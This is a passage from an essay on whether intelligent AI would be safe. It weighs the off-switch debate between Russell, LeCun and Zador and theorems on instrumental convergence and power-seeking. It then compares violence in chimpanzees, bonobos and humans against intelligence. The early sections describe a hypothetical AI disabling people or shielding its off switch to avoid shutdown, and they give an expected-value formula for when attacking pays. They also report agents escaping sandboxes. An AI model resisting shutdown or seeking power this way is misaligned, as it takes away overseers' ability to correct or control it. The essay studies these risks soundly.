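Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the robot's best plan, since they might retaliate. If there is a 5% chance that an attack fails and people destroy the robot before it gets the coffee, attacking has an expected value of 0.95, which is worse than the 0.99 the robot gets by leaving the person alone. This holds however much the coffee is worth, because that value multiplies both figures. Deterrence therefore still works when the stakes are high enough to outweigh a fixed aversion to attacking, but it doesn't protect a being that can't retaliate.

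Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have endless alternatives to killing, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes researchers want to avoid. An aversion to force would not prevent that outcome, because a forcefield need not hurt anyone.

LeCun and Zador also suggested building defensive robots to stop rogue ones. LeCun expected a specialised defender to beat a general-purpose machine with similar computing power. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, understood Russell to be worried that the defenders would carry weapons and might have the wrong objectives. Bengio suspected that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but Russell would not be.

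LeCun claimed that instrumental aims, which an agent adopts only as means, are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He asked why orangutans would otherwise show no domination behaviour. His own article says that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, which weakens the example. Orangutans may also have little to gain from dominating one another, or may not plan far enough ahead to see the gain. The strength of an instrumental aim depends on how much it contributes to the final goal. For the robot, disabling the person is worth 0.01 in one version of the task and 269 in another.

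### The "apex species" and evolved drives

LeCun made the argument again in 2023. According to The Decoder, he had no doubt that AI would eventually surpass humans in every domain, but expected humans to remain the "apex species" because the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He compared future AI to brilliant staff members who have no desire to take their leader's place. In another post, which Futurism quoted, he wrote that evolution had hardwired humans for dominance or submission and that AI assistants would have hardwired drives of their own. The reassurance in the 2019 article rested partly on AI having no evolved drives, whereas this one depends on engineers building in the right drives.

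The comparison with staff also assumes that staff and leader never want incompatible things badly enough to fight over them. Human staff depend on salaries, are bound by the law and can be fired by their leader, yet many dictators started out as trusted subordinates. Obedience can also be a good way to gain power, since people give more authority to those who have served them well.

An agent can destroy weaker beings without any urge to dominate them. People who put down ant poison, for example, usually just want a clean kitchen.

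Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar answer on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, they imagine an AI steering a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI avoids the trucks because a smashed robot can't fetch anything, so planning protects the robot as a survival instinct would. A chess program can similarly beat an opponent without feeling competitive. They argue that matter and energy are also useful for almost any goal, and that the danger comes from an AI acquiring them, whatever its motive.

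The victim is no better off for the lack of malice. But dodging trucks harms nobody, so the example needs further assumptions to show a threat to people. An agent's motive can also affect how far it takes a dangerous activity. Someone who needs a field to grow potatoes may stop at one field, while someone who enjoys taking land from the neighbours has no reason to stop.

LeCun has not changed his mind. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he describes future AI as a staff of research assistants who may be smarter than the scientists they work for, and says "we will still be their boss". After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, he said that such agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Forlini, 2026,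 *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). This is very close to Russell's point, since agents that do as they are asked can cause harm without any drive to dominate. But LeCun draws the opposite lesson, that better engineering would have prevented the break-in.

Speaking in Seoul that October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. This reassurance depends on AI's limited capability, not its drives, so it weakens as models improve. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, without a sudden leap to something that could rule over people.

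### How much depends on the environment

In much of the 2019 debate, the participants were discussing different environments. Russell specified one in which attacking was the best plan, Zador described others in which it wasn't, and each was right about the environments he described. Neither asked the more useful question of how probable it is, in an environment like the real world and given what we know about an AI's likely goals, that seeking power is the best plan or that training produces an agent that seeks it.

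Alexander Turner and colleagues proved some theorems in 2021 that help to make this question precise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the theorems and criticises the use people make of them. The model defines an agent's power in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts optimally, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Power here is roughly the agent's ability to get whatever it might turn out to want. Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options gives at least as much power as a state with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

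As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good, which is one state, or stay on and settle in any of ten others. If the eleven states are given random values, shutdown has the highest value only one time in eleven.

Thorstad objects by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has a hundred states and there are ten outside it, the same counting method implies that the agent will go to Dreamland ten times out of eleven. Either the danger is easy to fix by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the hundred states are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

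Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values shows much about real agents. A man who helps an old lady across the street might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an AI that can learn values reasonably well and is reasonably well trained. This is a fair criticism of counting the ways values could be shuffled, though it leaves open how good the training will be.

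### Useful aims and the aims agents pursue

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without obliterating every competitor because they may give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Heylighen objects that the standard argument assumes an agent with one overriding goal, which evolved agents don't have.

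In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers what an agent would have to give up to get something useful. Being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take. He also imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the milk. The agent is as single-minded as Russell's coffee robot, but nobody in the example is threatening to switch it off.

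These points fit into one formula. If *p* is the chance of being switched off, V the value of the task, *c* the agent's aversion to harming people and *k* the time and effort an attack takes, then the agent attacks when

(*p* − *r*)V > *c* + *k*

Russell's example sets *r*, *c* and *k* to zero, so any risk of being switched off is enough. In Gallow's example, *p* is zero, so the agent has nothing to gain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the argument for convergence without assuming that the agent dislikes humans, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". In the formula, this is like knowing that *p* is above zero without knowing the other terms.

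Gallow also asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources or self-improvement, the aims that sound most threatening. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that the safety concern remains after this kind of criticism but needs different evidence.

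An aversion to certain means also matters in a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem is about agents that can prevent someone from pressing their off button. Under Thornley's assumptions, such an agent will reliably do so if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterward, not about whether it interfered with the button. An agent that dislikes interfering violates this assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

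Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but shows that the idea often doesn't predict what an agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leave the rest at about 8% each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 25% instead of 11%. Without knowing an agent's goals, we therefore can't predict its choice by asking which position gives it more power.

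Tarsney considers whether an aversion to seeking power would offset an agent's tendency to seek it. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's preferences would have no reason to think an aversion more likely than an attraction, so the agent might still lean towards power on balance. But developers choose how to train their models, and it would make sense to assume we know nothing about a model's preferences only if developers were very bad at training.

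The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would be tempted by such power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Among many strong rivals, seeking power is risky, so the temptation is weaker.

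## Evidence from apes and domesticated animals

Chimpanzees and bonobos are probably the best natural test of whether equally intelligent animals can differ in violence. They are humans' closest living relatives, they look much alike, and their ancestors split only one or two million years ago. Chimpanzees have a reputation for being more violent than bonobos, which field records largely support for killing but not for everyday fighting.

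### Intelligence in chimpanzees and bonobos

*Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) compared 34 bonobos and 106 chimpanzees on the same 16 tasks. The apes were orphans of the illegal bushmeat trade and lived in African sanctuaries. The researchers grouped the tasks into six scales, and the species did not differ significantly on four of them: keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities, communicating by gesture, and learning by watching somebody else solve a problem.

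Chimpanzees did better on tasks about tools and causality, such as using a stick to get food that was out of reach. They got about 66 per cent right, against 51 per cent for bonobos. Bonobos did better on "theory of mind" tasks, which tested whether an ape followed a person's gaze and understood what the person was trying to do. They got about 53 per cent right, against 40 per cent for chimpanzees. Both differences remained when the researchers compared the bonobos with a subset of 34 chimpanzees of similar age and sex.

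Neither species is clearly more intelligent, though they aren't perfectly matched, and a sample of 34 bonobos could miss small differences. The researchers had predicted the bonobos' lead in theory of mind partly from their shyness, because shy children also tend to do well at it, so temperament and intelligence may not be entirely separate. But chimpanzees kill with their hands and teeth, so their modest advantage with tools is unlikely to explain why they kill more often.

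### Killing

Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies*, collected five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees (58 observed, 41 inferred and 53 suspected) in 15 of the 18 communities, and one suspected killing by bonobos. Researchers had watched chimpanzees for longer, a total of 426 years across the communities against 92 for bonobos. Even so, bonobos killing at the chimpanzees' average rate would have caused about 33 deaths in 92 years.

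The chimpanzee average combines very different killing rates. In the researchers' statistical model, the rate is about 30 times the bonobo rate for eastern chimpanzees but only about twice the bonobo rate for western chimpanzees, and that second difference could easily be due to chance. Both multiples are very uncertain because the data include only one suspected killing by bonobos. Still, eastern and western chimpanzees belong to one species and are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence is a poor explanation for the difference between them.

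When chimpanzees killed other chimpanzees, 92 per cent of the attackers were male. About two-thirds of the killings happened in attacks on another community, in which the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. A chimpanzee so heavily outnumbered is a weaker being, however strong it is on its own. Nursing infants were killed most often. Attackers sometimes snatched an infant and left the mother alive, even though they seemed able to kill her.

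Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the killing was due to human interference, such as deforestation or feeding the chimpanzees, which some researchers had blamed. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, a relatively undisturbed site where nobody had fed the chimpanzees.

The chimpanzees at Ngogo seem to have benefited greatly from killing their neighbours. They killed 21 between 1998 and 2008, and in 2009 they enlarged their territory by 22 per cent. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41 to 8 per cent. The share of trees in fruit did not rise. A before-and-after comparison of one community can't rule out every other cause, but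 gains this large would help explain how natural selection could favour a readiness to kill.

*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Ngogo chimpanzees, the largest known group in the wild, began to polarise in 2015 and had split into two groups by 2018. Over the next seven years, members of one group made 24 attacks on the other and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'* reports that another 14 adolescent or adult males who had not seemed ill disappeared. A later count in Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026) puts the dead at 28.

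Sandel suspects that the group had grown too large, that males were competing harder for food and mates, and that disease had killed several adults who linked the group's two halves. He cautions against calling the conflict a civil war.

*Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* (University of Arizona, 2026) reports that after a chimpanzee group split, some of its members killed others they had been friendly with for decades. The killers were presumably no more intelligent than before the split, and nothing suggests that their temperament had changed. Their friendliness apparently depended on belonging to the same group, and it did not protect the victims after the split.

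There is now also a documented death among bonobos. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in August 2024 at Kokolopori, a reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Four females and a male from one community attacked Rose, a female from another. Fifteen minutes later, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old infant. The juvenile's adolescent brother took the infant, dropped her from about three metres, swung her by the arm and dragged her along the ground. The siblings' mother then took over and carried the infant with care, but she may have had no milk. The infant died the next day.

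The researchers saw no injury on the infant's body that would explain her death, which they regard as a by-product of the attack on Rose. They compare the adolescent's rough handling to the way young bonobos treat unfamiliar prey. None of the animals seems to have meant to kill the infant, and the last one to hold her was looking after her.

### Fighting that stops short of killing

In *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024) used a stricter method than most earlier comparisons. Observers followed one male at a time and recorded every aggressive act by him or against him, including charges and chases. They followed 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori for 2,047 hours and 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania for 7,309 hours. Aggressive acts were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos as among the chimpanzees,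 and acts involving physical contact were 3.0 times as frequent.

These ratios include acts by and against females. Dividing the recorded acts by the hours of observation gives separate rates for each combination of the sexes:

| Aggressive acts per 100 hours | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Males against males | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Males against females | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Females against males | 4.0 | 0.2 |

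Male bonobos attacked one another about three and a half times as often as male chimpanzees did. Male chimpanzees attacked females more than three times as often as male bonobos did, and female bonobos attacked males over 20 times as often as female chimpanzees did. About 15 per cent of the aggressive acts in each species involved physical contact, which can mean anything from a slap to a serious bite. The researchers had no figures for wounds among bonobos, but museum skeletons suggest that chimpanzees suffer more injuries.

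Zoos allow chimpanzees and bonobos to be compared in similar living conditions. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, analysed 3,243 aggressive acts among 189 apes in 13 bonobo groups and nine chimpanzee groups. They found no overall difference between the species in total aggression or in aggression involving contact, though the statistical evidence for no difference was only weak to moderate. As in the wild, female bonobos were more aggressive towards males than female chimpanzees were.

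Groups of the same species varied widely. The three most aggressive groups included two of bonobos and one of chimpanzees, as did the three least aggressive. This variation may explain why studies in the wild disagree. Bryon and colleagues cite another comparison, between chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda and bonobos at Wamba in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which male chimpanzees showed more contact aggression than male bonobos. A comparison of only two or three groups of each species may mostly measure differences between groups.

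The zoo study can't show whether chimpanzees are more willing to kill, because zoo groups never meet hostile neighbours. It does show that how often apes fight is a poor predictor of how severely they fight or whom they hurt. An ape that slaps others 20 times a year but never does worse is less dangerous than one that slaps others five times a year and kills one of them every decade.

Bonobos also use superior numbers against individuals. According to *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, males were the victims in 85 per cent of the attacks by groups of females. These attacks rarely do much damage. Of 57 attacks on males in two communities, one caused an injury and another may have. But some are brutal, such as the one Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues (2025) describe in *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos*, in which several females attacked an adult male of their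 own group. Almost the whole group was present, and even some of his close maternal relatives didn't help him. Male bonobos are larger than females, so the females' advantage came from acting together.

### Reactive and proactive aggression

The primatologist Richard Wrangham thinks much confusion about apes and people comes from treating aggression as one trait. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2018), he argues that reactive and proactive aggression have different triggers, develop differently and use different brain pathways. In his account, humans resemble chimpanzees in their readiness for planned violence, but resemble bonobos in seldom lashing out.

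If proactive and reactive aggression have different biological causes, selection can change one without changing the other. Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that both types involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them. Breeders can produce rats that are unusually high in proactive and low in reactive aggression, the combination he attributes to humans.

*Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) gives a rough estimate that aggressive conflicts within a group are 100 to 1,000 times less common among humans than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. But humans have not been correspondingly peaceful towards neighbouring groups. *Killer species* (Wrangham, 2004) puts the annual death rate from killing between groups at about 140 per 100,000 for chimpanzees and 165 per 100,000 for hunter-gatherers. Low aggression within a group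 is therefore little assurance that its members will treat outsiders peacefully.

Bonobos fit the distinction between reactive and proactive aggression less neatly. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that most fighting within ape groups may be reactive, while lethal raids are proactive. If so, the high rate of fighting among males at Kokolopori would count against the view that bonobos have unusually little reactive aggression. But the observers didn't record which type each act was, and an ape's motive for a charge is hard to judge by watching.

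### Killing when the victim cannot fight back

In his 2004 essay, Wrangham argues that animals kill their neighbours when they compete for resources and can kill at little risk to themselves. Nearly all animals compete for resources, so whether they kill depends mostly on the risk. Chimpanzees travel in parties that change in size from hour to hour, and a large party sometimes meets a lone neighbour. Several males can hold the victim's hands and feet while others bite him, and the attackers are unlikely to get even a scratch.

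Chimpanzees seem to consider the odds. In an experiment that Wrangham describes, chimpanzees that heard the call of a single strange male advanced only if their party included at least three males. Otherwise they retreated.

Bonobos travel in more stable parties than chimpanzees and are seldom alone when they meet neighbours, so their peaceful record may partly reflect a lack of chances to attack an outnumbered neighbour. The attack on Rose is slight evidence against this, since five bonobos outnumbered her and she escaped with wounds. One case can't show how bonobos would behave if they often had such chances.

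The Hawk–Dove game is a simple model of how the cost of fighting affects the amount of it. Two evenly matched animals compete for a prize worth 2. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury costs 6. A Dove makes threats but runs away if its opponent attacks. There are three kinds of meeting:

- When two Doves meet, each has an even chance of the prize, so each gets 1 on average.
- When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0.
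- When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 2 or losing 6, so each gets −2 on average.

If a proportion *p* of the population plays Hawk, the average payoffs are

Hawk: −2*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 4*p*

Dove: 0 × *p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

Hawks and Doves do equally well when *p*, the share of Hawks, is one third. When Hawks are rarer than that, they do better than Doves and become more common. When they are more common, they meet one another too often and do worse. The population therefore settles at one third Hawks.

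If injuries do not reduce the payoff, two Hawks get 1 each on average, and Hawk's average payoff becomes 2 − *p*. This is 1 more than Dove's, however many others play Hawk, so Hawk is always the better strategy.

Mouginot and colleagues use the game to suggest why male chimpanzees fight one another less often than male bonobos do. A chimpanzee who starts a fight risks facing his rival's allies as well, and could be badly hurt or killed. In the numerical example, when the harm from an injury falls from 6 to 3, the share of Hawks doubles to two thirds, and the share of meetings in which two Hawks fight rises from one ninth to four ninths. Equals may therefore fight rarely because they are dangerous to one another rather than because they are gentle.

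The game is a less complete guide to what happens to the weak, because a Dove can always run away unhurt, which a chimpanzee can't do when five others are holding it down. The game explains why the strong would take what they want from the weak, but not why they would kill a victim who would willingly leave. Wrangham's explanation is that each killing leaves the neighbours with one fewer fighter for the next battle, which shifts the balance of power further towards the killers.

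The payoffs in the game normally stand for reproductive success. If they instead stood for what an animal wants, an animal with an aversion to fighting worth more than 1 would play Dove even when injuries subtracted nothing from its payoff.

### Tame foxes and self-domestication

Wild apes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of temperament, but selective breeding offers more control. *Being a Dog* recounts how the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for tameness in 1959. At first, most of the foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the experimenters selected roughly the tamest 10 per cent of each generation to breed. Several generations later, most of the foxes sought contact with people. Many also had floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and different coat colours, and their stress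 hormone levels had fallen.

*Williams Syndrome, Human Self-Domestication, and Language Evolution* reports that domesticated animals, including the tame foxes, outperform their wild relatives when the clue to a problem is a human gesture or glance, but not when the clue is non-social. If this is right, breeders can make an animal much less aggressive towards people without making it generally more or less intelligent.

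The link between tameness and social skill doesn't hold for every species. *Man's Underground Best Friend* found dog-like social skills in domestic ferrets but not in wild forms. But *Domestication and breeding objective did not shape the interpretation* found that domestication had no effect on how goats understood social or physical cues. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* notes that some dolphins and seals with long experience of people seem to understand human cues, although neither animal is domesticated.

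Later researchers have criticised accounts that describe the fox experiment as the taming of a wild animal. The founding foxes came from fur farms, where people had already been breeding foxes in captivity for about 50 years. *Fear and Foxes* describes genetic evidence that some of their ancestors came from Canada, where farmers on Prince Edward Island had bred foxes for their fur and ability to reproduce in captivity.

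*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* summarises the dispute. The critics, Lord and colleagues, pointed out that some physical traits later credited to selection for tameness were already present in the founding foxes. They also noted that the experimenters started with a few unusually friendly foxes, whose other traits could have spread by accident. One defender, Zeder, replied that signs of domestication in the founders are hardly evidence that domestication has no typical signs.

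These criticisms mainly weaken the idea that tameness causes floppy ears. They don't undermine the finding that the foxes' behaviour changed under selection, though decades on fur farms may have sped up the change. A more serious limitation here is that fear, aggression and friendliness all changed together, so nobody can tell from the foxes how much of the drop in danger came from a milder temper and how much from liking people. In his 2019 review, Wrangham treats tameness as low reactive aggression and considers its relationship to proactive aggression unknown.

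The self-domestication hypothesis is that bonobos and humans went through a process similar to domestication, but without a breeder. In bonobos, groups of females may have kept aggressive males from fathering the most offspring. In humans, Wrangham thinks, language allowed weaker men to plot together and execute bullies, a practice he dates back about 300,000 years. These planned killings often removed men with violent tempers. If he is right, human intelligence helped reduce reactive aggression, but only by making proactive aggression more effective.

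The evidence on bonobos is mixed. Male bonobos are less aggressive towards females than male chimpanzees are, as the hypothesis predicts. But Mouginot and colleagues found that males with more contact aggression mated more often in both species. At Kokolopori, the two male bonobos with the highest rates of contact aggression fathered 80 per cent of the offspring of the males in the study. It is hard to see how selection would reduce aggression between males under those conditions. Bryon and colleagues also think their zoo results count against the hypothesis.

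*The founder sociality hypothesis* (Brooks and Yamamoto, 2021) offers a different explanation for bonobo tolerance. The ancestors of bonobos probably crossed the Congo River when the water was low and found plenty of food and no established territories. Apes that could get along with strangers would have done best there, and later generations grew up in the more tolerant society these founders had created.

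A troop of olive baboons in Kenya provides evidence that a drop in aggression can last. In the mid-1980s the troop's most aggressive males ate infected garbage, and tuberculosis killed half of the troop's males. A decade later the troop was still unusually peaceful, even though other males had replaced every survivor. The newcomers had grown up in ordinary troops and became less aggressive after they arrived. Their intelligence can hardly have changed much, so this is some of the clearest evidence that violence can vary without a change in intelligence. But it is only one troop, and it suggests that a male baboon's aggressiveness depends heavily on the baboons he lives with.

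### Violence towards other species

Belyaev's team bred foxes to be gentle with people, not with mice, and apes that tolerate their own kind may not be gentle with other species either. *Hunting of mammals by central chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)* reports that chimpanzees at various sites hunt monkeys, bushbabies and small antelopes. Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021), in *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, note that bonobos of both sexes also hunt, but alone and when an opportunity arises. Most chimpanzee hunters are male. At some sites they cooperate, and at some they go out looking for prey.

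This difference in method could make chimpanzees more dangerous to monkeys even if the chimpanzees are no angrier. The effect on prey can be large. Wrangham's 2004 essay cites a finding that groups of red colobus monkeys were 46 per cent smaller in the core of a chimpanzee territory than near its borders. Monkeys near the borders were probably safer because chimpanzees avoid those areas for fear of their neighbours.

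An adult male gorilla is much bigger than any chimpanzee, but chimpanzees have attacked gorillas in Loango National Park in Gabon. Between 2014 and 2018, Southern and colleagues watched nine meetings between gorillas and one community of chimpanzees. All were peaceful, and twice the two species fed in the same tree. In 2019 they saw two attacks, each by a party of 27 chimpanzees, on groups of five and seven gorillas. In the first, about nine male chimpanzees surrounded the adult male gorilla and jumped on him until he retreated. In the second, the adult male fled early. An infant gorilla died in each attack. One female chimpanzee ate most of the second infant, but the chimpanzees didn't eat the first, so hunger can't be the whole explanation.

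Nine peaceful meetings were weaker evidence of safety than they might have seemed. If two in eleven meetings turn lethal on average, nine in a row will be peaceful by chance about one time in six. The circumstances probably mattered too. Both attacks took place at the edge of the chimpanzees' territory, one just after a border patrol and the other apparently at the start of one, when the males may already have been looking for neighbours to fight.

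## Studies of intelligence, violence and cruelty in people

People who expect intelligent machines to be safe sometimes appeal to an intuition about strangers. Somebody walking home late at night who sees a thuggish-looking man approaching would hardly hope that he is stupid, because an intelligent thug seems less of a threat. By the same reasoning, an intelligent machine might be less of a threat too.

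The intuition assumes that more intelligent people are less violent on average, which researchers can check. It also assumes a situation in which intelligence adds little to power. A mugger's IQ doesn't affect how hard he can punch, and a chance meeting gives him no time to plan. If the man had spent a month planning to kill the walker, greater intelligence would make him more likely to succeed.

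### Convictions and self-reported violence

Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where military service used to be compulsory and nearly every man took an intelligence test at about 18. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, matched the scores of 700,514 men with court records up to 2009. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2. Among the brothers in the study, men with no conviction for violence averaged 5.2 and those with at least one averaged 3.8, a gap of about ten IQ points.

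The two groups' scores overlap a good deal. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man with a conviction would outscore a randomly chosen man without one about three times in ten.

A poor or chaotic home might both lower a boy's test score and make him violent. Frisell and colleagues first adjusted for family income, single motherhood and town size, which barely changed the results. They then compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing, including things a census doesn't record. The coefficients below measure how strongly a man's score predicted a conviction, with values closer to zero meaning a weaker link.

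| Men compared | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Men from different families | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers who grew up apart | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers who grew up together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.10 |

If a man with an average score has a 6 per cent chance of a conviction, a coefficient of −0.19 implies a 12 per cent chance for a man two points below average and just under 3 per cent for a man two points above. With a coefficient of −0.10, the chances are about 9 and 4 per cent.

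Part of the drop from −0.19 to −0.10 comes from imperfect testing. Brothers tend to have similar abilities, so luck on the day of the test accounts for more of the difference between their scores. Frisell and colleagues calculated that this alone would weaken the coefficient for full brothers to between −0.14 and −0.17. The observed −0.10 is about 60 to 70 per cent of that, so shared family background seems to explain roughly a third of the link.

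The remaining two-thirds may not be an effect of intelligence itself. Full brothers probably resemble each other in impulsivity about as much as they do in intelligence, so comparing them can't separate the two. If impulsive boys do badly on tests and also get into fights, some of what looks like an effect of low intelligence is an effect of impulsivity.

*Association between intelligence quotient and violence perpetration in the English general population* (Jacob, Haro and Koyanagi, 2018) uses a survey that asked 6,872 people directly about violence. Among those with an estimated IQ of 70 to 79, 16.3 per cent had been in a physical fight or deliberately hit somebody in the previous five years, compared with 2.9 per cent of those with an IQ of 120 to 129. The odds ratio was about 6.5, and it fell to 2.25 after the researchers adjusted for demographic and behavioural factors, childhood adversity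 and mental illness. This adjustment may go too far, since low intelligence could contribute to some of those problems.

After the adjustment, the English figures show little sign of a trend above an IQ of about 110. Compared with people with an IQ of 120 to 129, those at 100 to 109 had 1.90 times the odds of violence, but those at 110 to 119 had only 1.07 times the odds, with a margin of error from 0.63 to 1.84. In Sweden, by contrast, conviction rates fell across the whole scale as IQ rose.

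Intelligence seems to make the most difference to reactive, or hot-tempered, violence. *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 131 studies by Ángel Romero-Martínez and two colleagues. Among the 33,118 people studied, those with higher intelligence tended to be slightly less aggressive, with correlations ranging from −0.09 to −0.20. Even at −0.20, differences in intelligence account for only 4 per cent of the variation in aggression. The link was mainly with reactive violence, perhaps because people with weaker verbal and problem-solving skills have fewer other ways to handle frustration.

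This fits the theoretical point that outbursts get in the way of an agent's plans, whereas calculated violence may serve them. The Swedish data fit it less well. People usually rob for gain, yet men convicted of robbery averaged 3.6, slightly below the 3.8 of men convicted of assault. However, the robbery average leaves out robbers who were never caught, and they may have scored higher.

### Violence that the studies miss

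Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under interrogation, which would exaggerate the link between low intelligence and violence. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* raises the same doubt about arrest records. Differences in who gets caught are unlikely to explain the whole link in Sweden. In the example above, a man two points below average was more than four times as likely to have a conviction as a man two points above. If the two were equally violent, the less intelligent man would have to be more than four times as likely to be caught and convicted.

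Surveys pick up violence that never reaches a court, but they depend on people's honesty. *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime* notes that people who feel they have much to lose may present themselves in a better light. Intelligent people often have more to lose, so surveys, like court records, may exaggerate the link between lower intelligence and violence. Agreement between the two sources is therefore less reassuring than it would be if their errors ran in opposite directions.

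Neither method counts harm that people do lawfully through others. The Swedish researchers counted crimes such as homicide, assault, robbery and kidnapping, and the English survey asked about fights and blows. A general who orders the shelling of a town might not be counted by either. Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018) point out in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* that IQ predicts occupational status. Intelligent people are therefore more likely to reach positions where they can give such orders. So more intelligent people could commit less violence themselves but cause as much total harm, or more.

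The headline figures also don't separate victims who could hit back from those who couldn't. If intelligent people fight less partly because they foresee the consequences, the link between intelligence and less violence might be weaker when the victim is a small child or an animal and no consequences are likely.

### Callous and manipulative personalities

Psychologists use the name "dark triad" for three traits that involve disregard for other people. Psychopathy combines callousness and lack of remorse with impulsiveness, narcissism is a sense of superiority, and Machiavellianism is a cold readiness to manipulate. Together they are roughly the closest thing personality research has to a measure of unfriendliness.

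O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested two opposing hypotheses about how intelligence relates to narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people are more exploitative because they can get away with it. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others because they can't succeed by respectable means. Across 48 samples with 10,313 people, the average correlations between intelligence and these traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, which supports neither hypothesis.

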